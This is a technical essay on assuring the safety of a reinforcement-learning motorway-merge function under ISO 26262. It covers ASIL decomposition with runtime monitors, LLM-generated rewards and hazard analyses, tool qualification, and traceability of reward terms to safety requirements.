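The developer now has to decide which part of the car must meet the ASIL D requirement. One option is the policy itself, but its safety depends on what it learned in training, so the reward, the simulator and the generator all become part of the safety argument. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider strong assurance of this kind infeasible at present. Testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates, and engineers do not understand the inner workings of neural networks well enough to supply the missing evidence.

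The other option is a runtime monitor, a component that checks each action the policy proposes and can override it. The idea predates modern AI. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei et al., 2023) traces it to the Simplex architecture and describes an aircraft version that switches to deterministic guidance if the aircraft is about to leave its permitted envelope. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) reports a proposal for an automotive "safety cage", in which engineers develop the complex control function under ordinary quality management and the simpler cage to a higher ASIL.

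ISO 26262 allows this through ASIL decomposition. The developer replaces one safety requirement with two redundant ones, each sufficient to achieve the safety goal, and assigns them to independent elements. An ASIL D requirement can split into D(D) and QM(D). The letters before the brackets give the level to which each element is developed, and the D in brackets records the original rating. In the merge, the monitor that enforces R1 and R2 gets D(D), and the policy gets QM(D). According to the functional-safety blog fs-micro, QM(D) keeps the ASIL D targets for random hardware failures but removes the ASIL requirements for systematic ones. A bad reward is a systematic error, so under this split the reward needs only ordinary quality management.

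Other splits do not have this effect. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) suggests pairing an AI component responsible for an ASIL D function with a simpler monitor, verified for example to ASIL B. Under the standard's decomposition rules, a B(D) monitor needs a B(D) partner. The policy would then have to meet ASIL B, and the assessor would still have to examine its objective.

Decomposition also requires the two elements to be sufficiently independent. Otherwise, both requirements keep the original ASIL, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains. *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*, by the certification consultancy exida, defines independence as the absence of two kinds of failure that would violate a safety goal: one element's failure causing the other's, and a single cause disabling both. A merge monitor that shares the policy's processor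 or power supply could fail this test.

The policy and the monitor can both approve an unsafe merge even when no part has broken. Suppose they use the same list of nearby vehicles, and the list omits a motorcycle because radar reflects weakly from it. Part 9 of ISO 26262 covers dependent failures but not nominal performance, so a developer could complete the required analysis and still miss this problem. The publisher's advance listing for the 2019 paper on decomposition, under the title *Extension and Application of ASIL-Decomposition and related DFA for AD systems*, describes ways to extend the analysis to SOTIF shortcomings. A merge project needs an extension of this kind before it relies on QM(D).

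### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo has deployed a monitor of this general type. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes an "independent onboard validation layer" that checks every trajectory the Waymo Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if one breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls this design "non-negotiable" for large driverless fleets. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* observes that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour Waymo over newer rivals.

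The layer is itself "AI-based" and, according to Waymo, uses "techniques like Reinforcement Learning and reasoning inspired by Generative AI". The post does not mention ISO 26262 or ASIL decomposition, so "independent" may mean only that the layer is separate from the Driver.

Two learned systems can still be independent in the standard's sense, since they can have different sensors, data and training, but an assessor would have more to check. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and Waymo does not state who or what wrote the validation layer's reward. Waymo's Critic already supplies training signals for the Driver. If it also helped to train the validation layer and scored short gaps too generously, the Driver would propose them and the layer would let them through. Waymo warns that without a good Critic the Driver risks "grading its own homework", and a shared Critic would create a similar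 risk for the layer.

Even with complete independence, the monitor in a D(D) and QM(D) split has to meet ASIL D by itself. If the monitor is learned, someone has to show that a neural network trained on some objective meets the highest level, which is the problem the split was meant to avoid. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) keeps machine learning out of a monitor's checking functions because it may make their behaviour unverifiable. Waymo's layer could still have a conventional core that enforces the fixed limits, with AI only supplying its inputs, but the post is not detailed enough to tell.

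### How far a monitor can replace an assessment of the objective

There is a good case for certifying the monitor and leaving the reward unassessed. R1 is one line of arithmetic that a person wrote and can defend. It stays the same even if the developer retrains the policy every week with rewards from any generator. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a well-assured guard can give strong confidence in a whole system while assuming little about its AI. Their clearest example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can check its position, and an ordinary guidance system can take over.

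The merge has some of the same advantages. Until the car crosses the line, it can stay on the slip road, which is fairly safe. The main things to measure are the distance and speed of the vehicle behind, and radar with conventional software might be able to do that. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several guards, each specialised for a narrow set of conditions, and a slip-road guard would suit that scheme. It would have to act early, because once the car is in the lane, emergency braking, the usual last resort, makes a collision from behind more likely.

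The reward still affects safety under this arrangement. Suppose the monitor misses one violation in 10,000. If the policy proposes a dangerous gap in one merge out of 100, one merge in a million goes wrong. If a worse reward leads the policy to propose such gaps in one merge out of five, the rate rises to one in 50,000 with the same certified monitor. Even when the monitor catches a dangerous gap, the car may end up braking hard on a slip road. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend an extra safety layer between the AI and the final backup, as in nuclear power stations, so that the backup rarely has to act.

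These figures also assume that the policy's dangerous proposals and the monitor's misses are unrelated, which is the weakest part of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a guard may be verified and still give no assurance if it shares the policy's model of the road, because "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model." Separate perception systems help, but some scenes are hard for every system. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million demands. If just 1% of the first system's failures come from scenes that also defeat the second, both fail together at least once in a million demands, or at least a hundred times as often.

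Experts disagree on how far anyone can demonstrate independence. For freight trains, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) recommends that one of two detection channels use no AI and that a statistical test confirm the channels' independence. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that tests can support modest confidence or reveal a dependence, but see no feasible way to validate independence at the level high assurance requires. Their caution seems right for a function rated ASIL D, because a statistical test relies on counting joint failures and there should be almost none.

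A monitor also enforces only what someone has stated as a rule and the car can sense. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of incidents in which, according to the City of San Francisco, robotaxis got in the way of emergency responders. No collision check would have prevented those. The merge has similar gaps:

| Behaviour | What a monitor would need | What still depends on the objective |
|---|---|---|
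| Enters a gap that is too short | R1, plus accurate sensing to the rear | How often the monitor has to intervene |
| Cuts in on a motorcycle that perception missed | Separate sensing that detects the motorcycle | Whether the policy leaves a margin for what it cannot see |
| Starts and abandons several merges, confusing other drivers | A rule on repeated attempts, which is hard to set | Most of the behaviour |
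| Blocks an ambulance on the slip road | A rule, plus reliable detection of emergency vehicles | All of it, if either is missing |

An assessor can draw up such a table for any function. If a monitor fully covers a hazard, the objective can stay at QM. If it doesn't, safety depends at least partly on what training rewarded, so the assessor has to examine the objective.

### When a language model drafts the hazard analysis

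So far, people have written the safety goals. Nouri and colleagues, several of them at Volvo Cars, tested whether a language model could do it. They gave GPT-4 an item definition and used a chain of prompts to take it from hazards to safety goals, with no human intervention. They chose collision avoidance by evasive steering as the function because earlier tests had shown that a familiar function would overstate the model's ability. In those tests, without a description of the function, the model produced sensible hazards for automatic emergency braking, on which much has been published, but incorrect results for evasive steering.

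The chain produced a full analysis in less than a day, far faster than a team of experts. Nine safety experts from three companies then reviewed 20 of its hazardous events without knowing whether a person or an AI had done the work, and made 71 comments. In one entry, the scenario had a lorry approaching from the left, but the severity reasoning described it as "a large stationary object". One reviewer asked how the analysis had arrived at a severity rating of S2 when the car might have been travelling at 130 km/h. Several safety goals overlapped or used vague terms such as "when necessary". The experts still rated the wording of the goals favourably on average, but they disagreed on whether the model had found all the relevant events. One who doubted that the analysis was complete later conceded that finding scenarios is "more like a craft" and that no systematic method exists.

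Nouri and colleagues then improved the prompts and tried the tool on an unpublished function at a car company. Four engineers there found the safety goals generally well structured, though some did not fully cover their hazardous events. The researchers left people to remove irrelevant goals, because the model might have discarded relevant ones. *Unlocking Automotive Safety*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes a tool that divides the work similarly. A language model proposes severity, exposure and controllability ratings with reasons, and engineers approve or change them. The institute offers the tool to industry partners, so its account of the benefits is partly promotional.

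GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones would probably avoid many of these mistakes. People would still need to check the ratings carefully, because changing a single one can make all later work less strict. If a model rates the merge C2 instead of C3, and justifies this with a plausible remark about the driver behind, the function drops from ASIL D to ASIL C.

Language models can write a monitor's rules as well. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns a user's instructions into a "safe set", the range of conditions in which a simulated lane-keeping car must remain. A mathematical condition on the controls then keeps the expected probability of staying in that set above a chosen level, provided the car starts out safe enough and the model of its dynamics holds. The theorem applies to whatever set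 the controller receives, so if a safe set for the merge omitted the braking of the vehicle behind, the proof would still hold and the cut-ins would continue. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) would let language models draft such specifications but would not accept the drafts at face value, and would still use formal methods to build and enforce monitors.

Now suppose the merge team uses three language models, all working from the same paragraph of English. One writes the reward, another drafts the safety goals, and the third checks the reward against the goals. The paragraph asks for a smooth merge without collisions and does not mention the driver behind. The reward and the goals both omit that driver, so the check finds no conflict. Using models from three different companies would help only a little, since all three would start from the same incomplete text and have probably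 learned from much the same public material.

A person therefore has to settle some of these questions on authority that does not come from the models, most importantly what the function is for, which harms count, how to rate them and how much risk is acceptable. People miss hazards too, and a model may well find some of these, so there is good reason to let it propose as many as it can. But deciding how hard the driver behind may have to brake means deciding how much risk the developer imposes on other people. A named engineer with the power to refuse should make that decision and sign the safety goals before anyone compares a reward with them.

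## Qualifying the generating model as a development tool

Car makers already rely on software that nobody on the project wrote. A compiler turns source code into the machine code that runs in the car, and a faulty compiler can put a defect into a correct program. ISO 26262 deals with this risk in clause 11 of Part 8, "Confidence in the use of software tools". If the language model that wrote the merge reward counts as a tool under this clause, the developer has to show either that later checks would catch its mistakes or that the model is trustworthy enough for the job.

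### Whether the generator counts as a tool

Clause 11 covers tools "incorporated for the development of a system, or its hardware or software elements", according to *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)* (Guo, 2022), a post by an engineer at the chipmaker Renesas. itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)* counts code generators among these tools, and *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) applies the clause to the software that trains neural networks. None of these sources discusses a language model that writes rewards, but such a model very probably counts as a tool under the clause, because it does much the same job as a code generator.

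The merge reward's code never goes into the car, but the reward affects the car through the policy. Guo gives a high impact rating to TensorFlow, a program for training neural networks, because the trained network ends up in the car. Guo gives a low rating to a simulator that engineers use only for quick checks, because its output stays out of the product. The reasoning for TensorFlow also applies to the merge reward, to a critic whose scores train the policy, and to a teacher model that the policy imitates.

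The tool also includes more than the language model. *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021) lists what the developer has to record first, including the tool's configuration, its use case and the highest ASIL involved. For the merge, the configuration includes the model version, the prompt, the sampling settings and the rule for choosing the winning reward. Siemens points out that the rating depends on both the tool and how a team uses it. The same language model could therefore need no qualification for formatting reports but a great deal for writing rewards.

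Whether the generating model needs qualification can depend on the ASIL. The standard's table of qualification methods, as reproduced by TÜV SÜD, has columns for ASIL A to D but none for QM. If an independent monitor is assigned ASIL D(D) and the policy only QM(D), the developer can argue that the model that generated the reward needs no qualification. If a language model also wrote the monitor's rules, that use of the model would fall under ASIL D. If the merge team has no independent monitor, the policy itself is assigned ASIL D.

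### Impact, detection and the merge reward

The developer rates the tool on two scales, which Bagnara summarises. Tool impact (TI) is TI1 if the tool can neither introduce an error into the product nor fail to detect one, and TI2 if it can do either. Tool error detection (TD) measures confidence that the project will prevent or detect the tool's malfunctions and the wrong output they cause. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium, and TD3 low or unknown. Together they give the tool confidence level (TCL):

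| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The tool confidence level (TCL) indicates how much confidence in a tool is required, not how much has been established, so TCL3 is the most demanding level. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials* explains that TCL2 and TCL3 tools require qualification, while TCL1 tools do not.

The merge generator is TI2, so its tool confidence level depends on error detection. Suppose the policy trained on R = S − 50·C enters a gap shorter than R1 allows in one merge out of 100, and one in ten of those merges ends in a collision. That is one collision per 1,000 merges.

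Suppose the checks are weak, and the engineers only read the reward code and count collisions in 500 simulated merges. If a bad reward causes a collision in one of every 1,000 merges, there is a 61% chance (0.999^500) that they see none and accept it. Tool error detection is therefore rated TD3, and the generator needs tool confidence level TCL3. Guo reasons similarly about training tools, arguing that a faulty code generator will often produce code that does not compile, but nobody can tell whether a trained network is correct by examining it. A bad reward is also hard to detect because it compiles and trains without any error message.

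With stronger checks, the team measures the gap behind the car each time it crosses the lane line. This greatly improves detection without any extra tests. If 1% of merges violate R1, the chance of seeing no violation in the same 500 merges is 0.99^500, or 0.7%. With 50,000 merges, the team would be equally likely to notice a violation rate of only one in 10,000. If it also tests R2 and covers the difficult traffic conditions, it can argue for TD1, which would lower the generator to TCL1, where it needs no qualification. Guo recommends this route for an image classifier, where 500 test images leave detection at TD3 and "a much larger number" raises it to TD1, but does not say how many images are enough.

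However, the 0.7% applies to a single reward, and a loop like Eureka's produces many. If the loop produced 40 equally bad rewards and the team tested each on 500 fresh merges, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 23%. The team therefore needs a final test that it did not use to choose the reward.

Lowering the generator's rating also makes other tools more important. Bagnara notes that manually checking a compiler's output can reduce or remove the need to qualify the compiler, whereas a code checker needs more qualification if its results are used to justify skipping tests. The merge simulator and the script that measures gaps are now TI2, because either could miss a bad reward. The developer still benefits, because the script has a clear specification in R1 and an engineer can check its output against answers worked out by hand.

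### When the tool does what it was told

The TCL1 argument has a weakness because detection is defined in terms of malfunctions and erroneous output. Suppose the prompt asks for a car that reaches motorway speed without colliding, and the language model returns R = S − 50·C. This output meets the engineers' request, which left out the driver behind, so on a strict reading there is no tool error to detect. A tool evaluation could therefore correctly conclude TCL1 even though the reward teaches the car to cut in.

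The stronger checks caught the flaw only because R1 came from the hazard analysis rather than the prompt. They would miss a flaw that the hazard analysis had also overlooked. For example, a car that ignores a good gap and continues along the hard shoulder never crosses the lane line, so it cannot violate R1, and R2 applies only when no gap is available. Checking even 50,000 merges against both requirements would not detect this flaw.

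The second route is therefore sound for errors that the written requirements define, but not for wrong intentions. Qualifying the generator would not help with these either, since even a perfect generator would turn an incomplete prompt into an incomplete reward. Finding the missing requirement belongs in the SOTIF analysis. An assessor can accept TCL1 for the merge generator, but should ask where each check came from and should not treat the rating as evidence that the reward is right.

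### Why the qualification methods fit badly

If the developer cannot justify TCL1, ISO 26262 offers four methods of qualifying the tool, all of them a poor match for a language model. For a TCL3 tool, TÜV SÜD's table lists confidence from use and evaluation of the tool's development process as highly recommended at ASIL A and B. At ASIL C and D, it lists validation of the tool and development to a safety standard as highly recommended.

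Confidence from use requires evidence that people have already used the tool for the same purpose in comparable cases, as Analog Devices explains. Popular language models have many users, but very few use them to write merge rewards. Vendors also replace hosted models and withdraw old versions, so a developer may have experience with a model it can no longer run. A developer can avoid this second problem by downloading an open-weight model and keeping the file.

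An assessor evaluates the development process by examining how the vendor built the tool. A language-model vendor may have excellent version control and testing, but the model's behaviour comes mostly from training on vast amounts of data, about which vendors publish little. No requirement in the vendor's development process describes a good driving reward.

Validation looks more promising because the developer can do it without the vendor's help. Bagnara describes it as testing the tool against its functional specification, in the user's environment and in the exact production configuration. A good test suite for a C compiler has tens of thousands of tests, and the C language definition determines which results are correct. Rewards have no comparable test suite or definition of correct results. Many different rewards can produce a safe merge, and one that works in light simulated traffic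 may fail in dense traffic.

Language models also vary in ways that compilers do not. The same prompt can produce different code each time, so the developer has to repeat every test many times. Turning off random sampling makes the answers more alike, but the model may then repeat the same wrong answer. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) describes "prompt brittleness", in which a small change of wording causes a large change in output. A validation result for one prompt may therefore not hold after an engineer rewrites a sentence in it. Compilers are sensitive to their settings too, as Bagnara warns, but those settings come from a documented list.

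Development to a safety standard is the least realistic method. According to a note to the table, no safety standard fully applies to building software tools, but a vendor may select relevant requirements from one. General-purpose language models have no record of being developed to such requirements, and a vendor could hardly create one after training.

A certificate from the vendor would not solve these problems. Bagnara, whose company sells code-checking software, insists that a tool "cannot be certified, it can be qualified", and that its user has final responsibility. The railway software standard EN 50128, which Bagnara quotes, suggests a more practical approach. When a tool replaces manual work, the developer can justify its output through the same steps as if a person had done it. For the merge, this would mean reviewing and testing the reward as though a new engineer had written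 it. ISO 26262's TCL1 route is much the same.

### Measured failures in generated driving code

The closest measurements come from *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel et al., 2025), in which researchers at Volvo Cars, Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg tested language models on code that controls a car directly. They gave four tasks to GPT-4 Turbo and five open models (CodeLlama, CodeGemma, Mistral and two from DeepSeek). Each model wrote 20 Python programs per task, which the researchers ran in a traffic simulator. A program succeeded only if it passed every test and met all the requirements. In the hardest tests, another vehicle cut in and braked, leaving less time than a skilled driver needs to react.

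| Task | GPT-4 successes out of 20 | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Brake above a set speed | 20 | 4 to 17 successes each |
| Move right if another vehicle is in the lane | 18 | Only DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral succeeded at all |
| Adapt speed to the vehicle ahead | 6 | Mistral 3, CodeGemma 1, others 0 |
| Change lanes to avoid a collision | 1 | 0 |

Many of the open models' programs did not run. GPT-4's usually did. Of its 40 programs for the last two tasks, 3 could not run, 7 succeeded, and 30 ran but failed at least one test. These failures were harder to spot, because a program that changes lanes slightly too late is less obviously wrong than one that crashes as soon as it starts.

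Some of those late lane changes came from badly chosen thresholds, such as the safe distance to the vehicle ahead. The researchers had supplied no values, and noted that these must be tuned or taken from standards, regulations or a company's own experts. Other programs divided by the speed difference between two cars without handling a difference of zero. CodeGemma's programs often treated the first vehicle in the simulator's list as the one in front. In the second task, some programs requested the same lane change twice and sent the car off the road.

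Current models would make far fewer coding errors, but someone would still have to give them the braking limit of 3 m/s² that the merge team chose. The samples were also small, so even GPT-4's perfect score on the braking task is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 14%. To show a rate below one in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 correct programs in a row.

Nouri, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software*, let the models correct programs that failed. A script described the failed tests in plain language, and the model wrote a second version. GPT-4 made 20 attempts at the collision-avoidance task, producing 40 versions. The 26th was the first to pass all seven tests, up from four for the version before it. But six of the 20 corrections introduced errors that stopped the program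 in some or all scenarios, and only five of the other 14 improved on the original. The test system flagged the regressions automatically.

This supports relying on checks more than on the generator. It also shows that the checks can lose their independence from the generator, because the correction prompt described the test scenarios and results. A program that passes after such feedback may fit those seven tests better than it fits real traffic. The researchers presented their system as a prototype for early design work and wrote that production use would need a full tool qualification process.

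They also interviewed 11 experts at two car makers, all of whom found the system useful or very useful. Some stressed that people must still review the code. Earlier research had found that programmers often misjudge generated code, but three experts with experience of reviewing it disagreed, and one thought it easier to understand than human-written code. A team that wants to count human review towards TD1 should therefore measure how well it works, for instance by giving reviewers rewards with known flaws and recording how many of the flaws they find. The first study similarly proposes mixing failed programs into the review.

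### What the AI documents add

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, explicitly covers the use of AI to design and develop safety-related functions. As a technical report, it gives information but sets no requirements. According to ISO/IEC, mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. One heading in the report is "Non-existence of an a priori specification", and the same problem makes a reward generator hard to validate.

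*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) summarises how TR 5469 sorts AI by what it does and by how well existing methods can handle it. The six usage levels run from A1, where AI makes automated decisions inside a safety system, to D, where it has no effect on the safety function. Existing techniques are enough for class I AI, partly enough for class II and inadequate for class III. The paper's hydrogen prediction system is level D because it only informs operators, while a separate, conventional system performs emergency shutdowns. A merge policy with a fully independent monitor would have a similar structure.

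Under TR 5469, a model that writes rewards belongs in the B levels, which are for AI used only during development. Its technology class is probably III. However, TR 5469 deals with safety functions that work as guards or protective devices, and offers no method for AI used to make the basic design inherently safe. It therefore applies better to a language model that writes a monitor's rules than to one that writes a reward for ordinary driving.

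Requirements are being developed in the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, which BSI, the British standards body, describes as the work of a joint group of AI and functional safety experts. The first part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, entered the work programme in May 2024. According to the abstract in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project entry, it will set requirements for AI used to "design, develop and verify" safety-related functions, to be applied together with existing safety standards. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, gives examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

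Otten and colleagues, at the FZI research centre in Karlsruhe, propose a simpler scheme that a company could use now. They rate each use of a language model by its autonomy, from 0 (assisted) to 3 (fully automated), and by the impact of a wrong answer. A loop that writes, selects and trains on rewards without human review would be level 3 with high impact, which calls for extensive validation and a fallback. If an engineer supervises the loop, the autonomy level drops to 2, whether or not the engineer can recognise a bad reward. A tool error detection (TD) rating based on measured detection would therefore be more informative for the merge.

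Under ISO/PAS 8800, which has its own clause on AI tools, the merge generator would probably go through the same TI and TD ratings as before. *ISO/PAS 8800* by Validas, a tool qualification specialist, treats the principles of ISO 26262's clause 11 as directly applicable there. The specification itself offers little else for this case. ISO relates its guidance to usage levels A1, A2 and C of TR 5469, but not to the B levels.

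ISO/PAS 8800 may be more useful for critics. Its scope excludes the development of AI elements outside the vehicle but includes their interactions with AI inside it when these can affect safety directly or indirectly. ISO's example of an indirect effect is field monitoring by an external element. A critic that searches fleet records for bad driving, as Waymo's does, comes close to this example, but a language model that wrote a reward once before training does not. The developer would have to consider how the critic's mistakes could affect the car, though the critic's own development would remain outside the scope. ISO suggests using the document as a reference for such external elements when they have no specific guidance.

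## Recording provenance and tracing the objective to safety requirements

Rating the merge generator as a tool depends on facts about its past use, such as how many rewards it produced and where each check came from. The team has to record these facts while the generator is in use, because it can't get an explanation from a language model's session after it ends, as it could from an engineer a year after they wrote a reward by hand.

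The project needs separate records of provenance and traceability. The provenance record covers what produced the objective, from which inputs, when, and who approved it. The traceability record links each part of the objective to the hazard and requirement it serves, and to the tests that check it. Even if the merge team documented every step that led to R = S − 50·C, the reward would still ignore the driver behind. If a reward had a term for every requirement but no record of its origin, an assessor could not tell whether the team had picked it from three candidates or 400. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) makes the same distinction for software in general and warns against treating production records as automatic proof that a requirement is satisfied.

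### What the provenance record should contain

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, ask developers to put the reward function in the model's development log. They do not address who or what wrote it, so a generated reward needs more fields. Two software formats offer useful models. SLSA, an industry specification for protecting the software supply chain, records the inputs, settings and build platform behind a piece of software. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a similar record for code that AI agents write. Adapted to the merge reward, the fields could be:

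| Field | What the team records | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Generator and version | Model requested, exact version that answered, date | Whether the tool evaluation covered this version |
| Prompt and context | Task description, simulator code, feedback after each round | Whether the request mentioned the driver behind, and whether the feedback gave away the final tests |
| Sampling settings | Randomness setting, seed, number of answers requested | Whether the same request produces similar rewards again |
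| Candidates and scores | All 40 rewards with their results, including failures | How many chances a bad reward had to pass by luck |
| Selection rule | "Fewest collisions in 500 simulated merges", fixed before the run | Whether the rule measured any safety requirement, and whether the winner really won |
| Human edits | Each change after generation, with a name and reason | Which terms and weights people chose, and whether they retested afterwards |
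| Approver | Named engineer, date, evidence that engineer saw | Whether the approver was competent and free to refuse |
| Hashes | Fingerprints of the reward file, simulator, training settings and final policy | Whether the reviewed reward is the one behind the policy in the car |

The version field matters most for hosted models, which vendors can replace. Kainan and Hershman give an example in which a general model name refers to a particular dated version. Their format makes the fields for both names and for the human reviewers optional, but all three should be mandatory for a safety-related reward.

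SLSA suggests keeping only the intermediate files that are likely to be useful later and hard to reproduce. Storing every candidate reward fits this guidance, because rejected rewards are likely to be useful later and the same prompt may never produce them again.

A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and changing one character of the file changes the hash. If the approver's record and the training log contain the same hash, the approver signed the file that the training system loaded. Showing that the finished policy was trained with that file is harder, since anyone can type two hashes into a form. Retraining rarely confirms the connection, because small random differences usually produce a policy with a different hash. The assessor therefore has to rely on the training platform to record the connection automatically.

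### The York case study

Engineers on conventional projects trace safety goals to tests and back. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) found few concrete methods for doing this with machine learning. One proposal it reviewed linked six kinds of engineering model in a matrix but did not explain why the linked items belonged together. The paper recommends adding "satisfaction arguments", which explain how the design meets each requirement.

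In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) at the University of York traced the safety requirements for a function that keeps a car centred in its motorway lane, using a camera model to detect the lane markings. The top requirement is that the car stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this they derived a requirement that the perception system's estimate of the car's sideways position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames.

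They then derived requirements for the model itself. Its accuracy must be at least 0.889, its recall (the share of real markings it finds) above 0.910, and its precision (the share of its detections that are real) above 0.995. A table lists each link and cites the paragraph that justifies it.

Those paragraphs let a reader check the numbers. Shahbeigi and colleagues first calculated that at most 2.7% of frames could be wrong, an accuracy of 0.973. They then lowered the required accuracy to 0.889, citing offline test results and other safeguards in the design, but did not show how they got that number from these. The lower figure allows about four times as many errors, while the recall and precision limits still assume 2.7%.

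The 2.7% also looks doubtful. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full derivation to later work, but their inputs reproduce the figure if each frame is 5% more likely to fail than the one before and all 143 fail. Under that formula, the probability of failure passes 100% after about 75 frames. Capping it at 100% would give a much looser limit, so 0.889 may be acceptable after all, though not for the reason recorded. An assessor could not have found these problems in a table that showed only which requirement led to which.

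### What changes for a reward

The York requirements are criteria that a finished model must meet. A reward term only influences training, so its row in the trace table also needs a test of the trained policy.

In an example from Imrie and colleagues, a simulated delivery vehicle had to reach its destination in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. Its reward had a term for each requirement: progress towards the destination, a small penalty for each step in an unsafe zone, and a large penalty for a collision. The vehicle met all three requirements in randomly generated missions, but when it started close to the obstacle, it reached its destination in only 57.6% of missions and averaged 23 steps in unsafe zones.

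Their printed formula also subtracts penalties that are already negative, which would reward collisions. The vehicle hit the obstacle in only 7.6% of its first 1,000 tests, so the code presumably uses the correct sign. A trace table should identify the code that trained the policy by its hash, because a formula in a report may differ from the code.

Reward weights also differ from the York model's limits because changing one weight can undo the reasoning behind another, whereas changing the model's precision limit leaves its recall limit in place. *RL-STPA* (2026), a hazard analysis method for reinforcement learning, notes that a single reward function usually covers all objectives in training, though engineers can evaluate the trained policy on separate parts of it. A merge team could apply this by logging the score from each reward term separately.

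The order of work also differs, because the York researchers derived their requirements from the top down, while a generated reward often exists before anyone traces it to safety requirements. Engineers may therefore be tempted to find a requirement for every term in it.

### One complete row for the merge

Suppose the engineers add R1, the requirement for a sufficient gap behind the car, to the prompt and the language model returns:

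R = S − 50·C − 60·V − 3·B

V is 1 if the car starts to cross the lane line with too small a gap behind it, and 0 otherwise. B is the number of seconds the car spends braking. The team can now fill in a row for V, shown here from top to bottom:

| Link | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car enters the motorway lane without enough room |
| Hazardous event | It enters just ahead of a faster vehicle in dense traffic (S3, E4, C3: ASIL D) |
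| Safety goal | Never make the vehicle behind brake harder than 3 m/s² |
| Requirement | R1: a gap of at least g = Δv + Δv²/6 + 5 metres when the car starts to cross the line |
| Reward term | −60·V, with the line number and file hash |
| Justification | A drive lasts 60 seconds and the car needs time to reach target speed, so S is below 60. Any drive with a violation scores below 0. Stopping on the slip road scores 0. |
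| Test of the term | At Δv = 5 m/s, g is about 14 metres. A 13-metre gap must give V = 1 and a 15-metre gap V = 0. |
| Test of the policy | No violations in 50,000 new simulated merges, which indicates a rate below 60 per million at 95% confidence |

Reading the table from requirements to reward terms shows which requirements have no term. R2, which requires the car to stop before the slip road ends, has none. That is acceptable if its row lists the runtime monitor that enforces R2, but an empty row would be a finding.

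Reading the trace from terms to requirements reveals orphans, which are terms that no requirement explains. S is not an orphan, because the intended function includes joining at the speed of traffic, but the link is imperfect because S counts seconds at target speed in any lane. B is an orphan. The generated code includes a comment that B "encourages smooth driving", but no requirement limits braking time, and R2 sometimes requires braking.

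B invalidates the justification for V, even though B looks harmless. Stopping from 20 m/s at 3 m/s² takes 6.7 seconds and now loses 20 points. A car that cuts in, reaches target speed after 15 seconds and avoids a crash scores 45 − 60 = −15. So if no safe gap opens during the drive, cutting in scores better than stopping as long as the chance of a crash is below about 5%.

The simplest remedy is to delete B and retrain. If the engineers want smoother braking, they should write a requirement for it and recalculate the weights. With B at its present weight, V would need a weight above 80 to make stopping the better choice again. Inventing a "smoothness" requirement just to fill the empty cell would hide the conflict.

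### Objectives that are hard to trace

A learned critic has no terms to list in the table. Engineers can still link R1 to pairs of example merges that differ only in the gap, and record how often the critic ranks the safe merge higher. They can also trace the critic's training data and instructions. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe a similar 2018 proposal to replace a neural network's low-level requirements with its datasets, architecture and learning settings, but they think it lacks detail.

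These links run in only one direction. Paired examples can show that the critic penalises short gaps, but nobody can list everything else it rewards or rule out an orphan. A developer can limit the damage by capping the critic's share of the reward. Suppose the developer replaces B with a critic that gives each drive 0 to 5 points for smoothness. Whatever the critic rewards, it can change the total by at most 5 points, and a weight above 65 on V outweighs it. If the critic supplies the whole reward, no such cap is possible and the argument depends on tests.

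A generator's explanation for a term may not be the actual reason the term is there. The comment about smooth driving is also generated text, and the model could have written a plausible explanation for almost any term. In a loop like Eureka's, a useless or harmful term can also survive because the rest of its candidate scored well. The provenance record helps because it shows in which round the term first appeared and whether scores improved.

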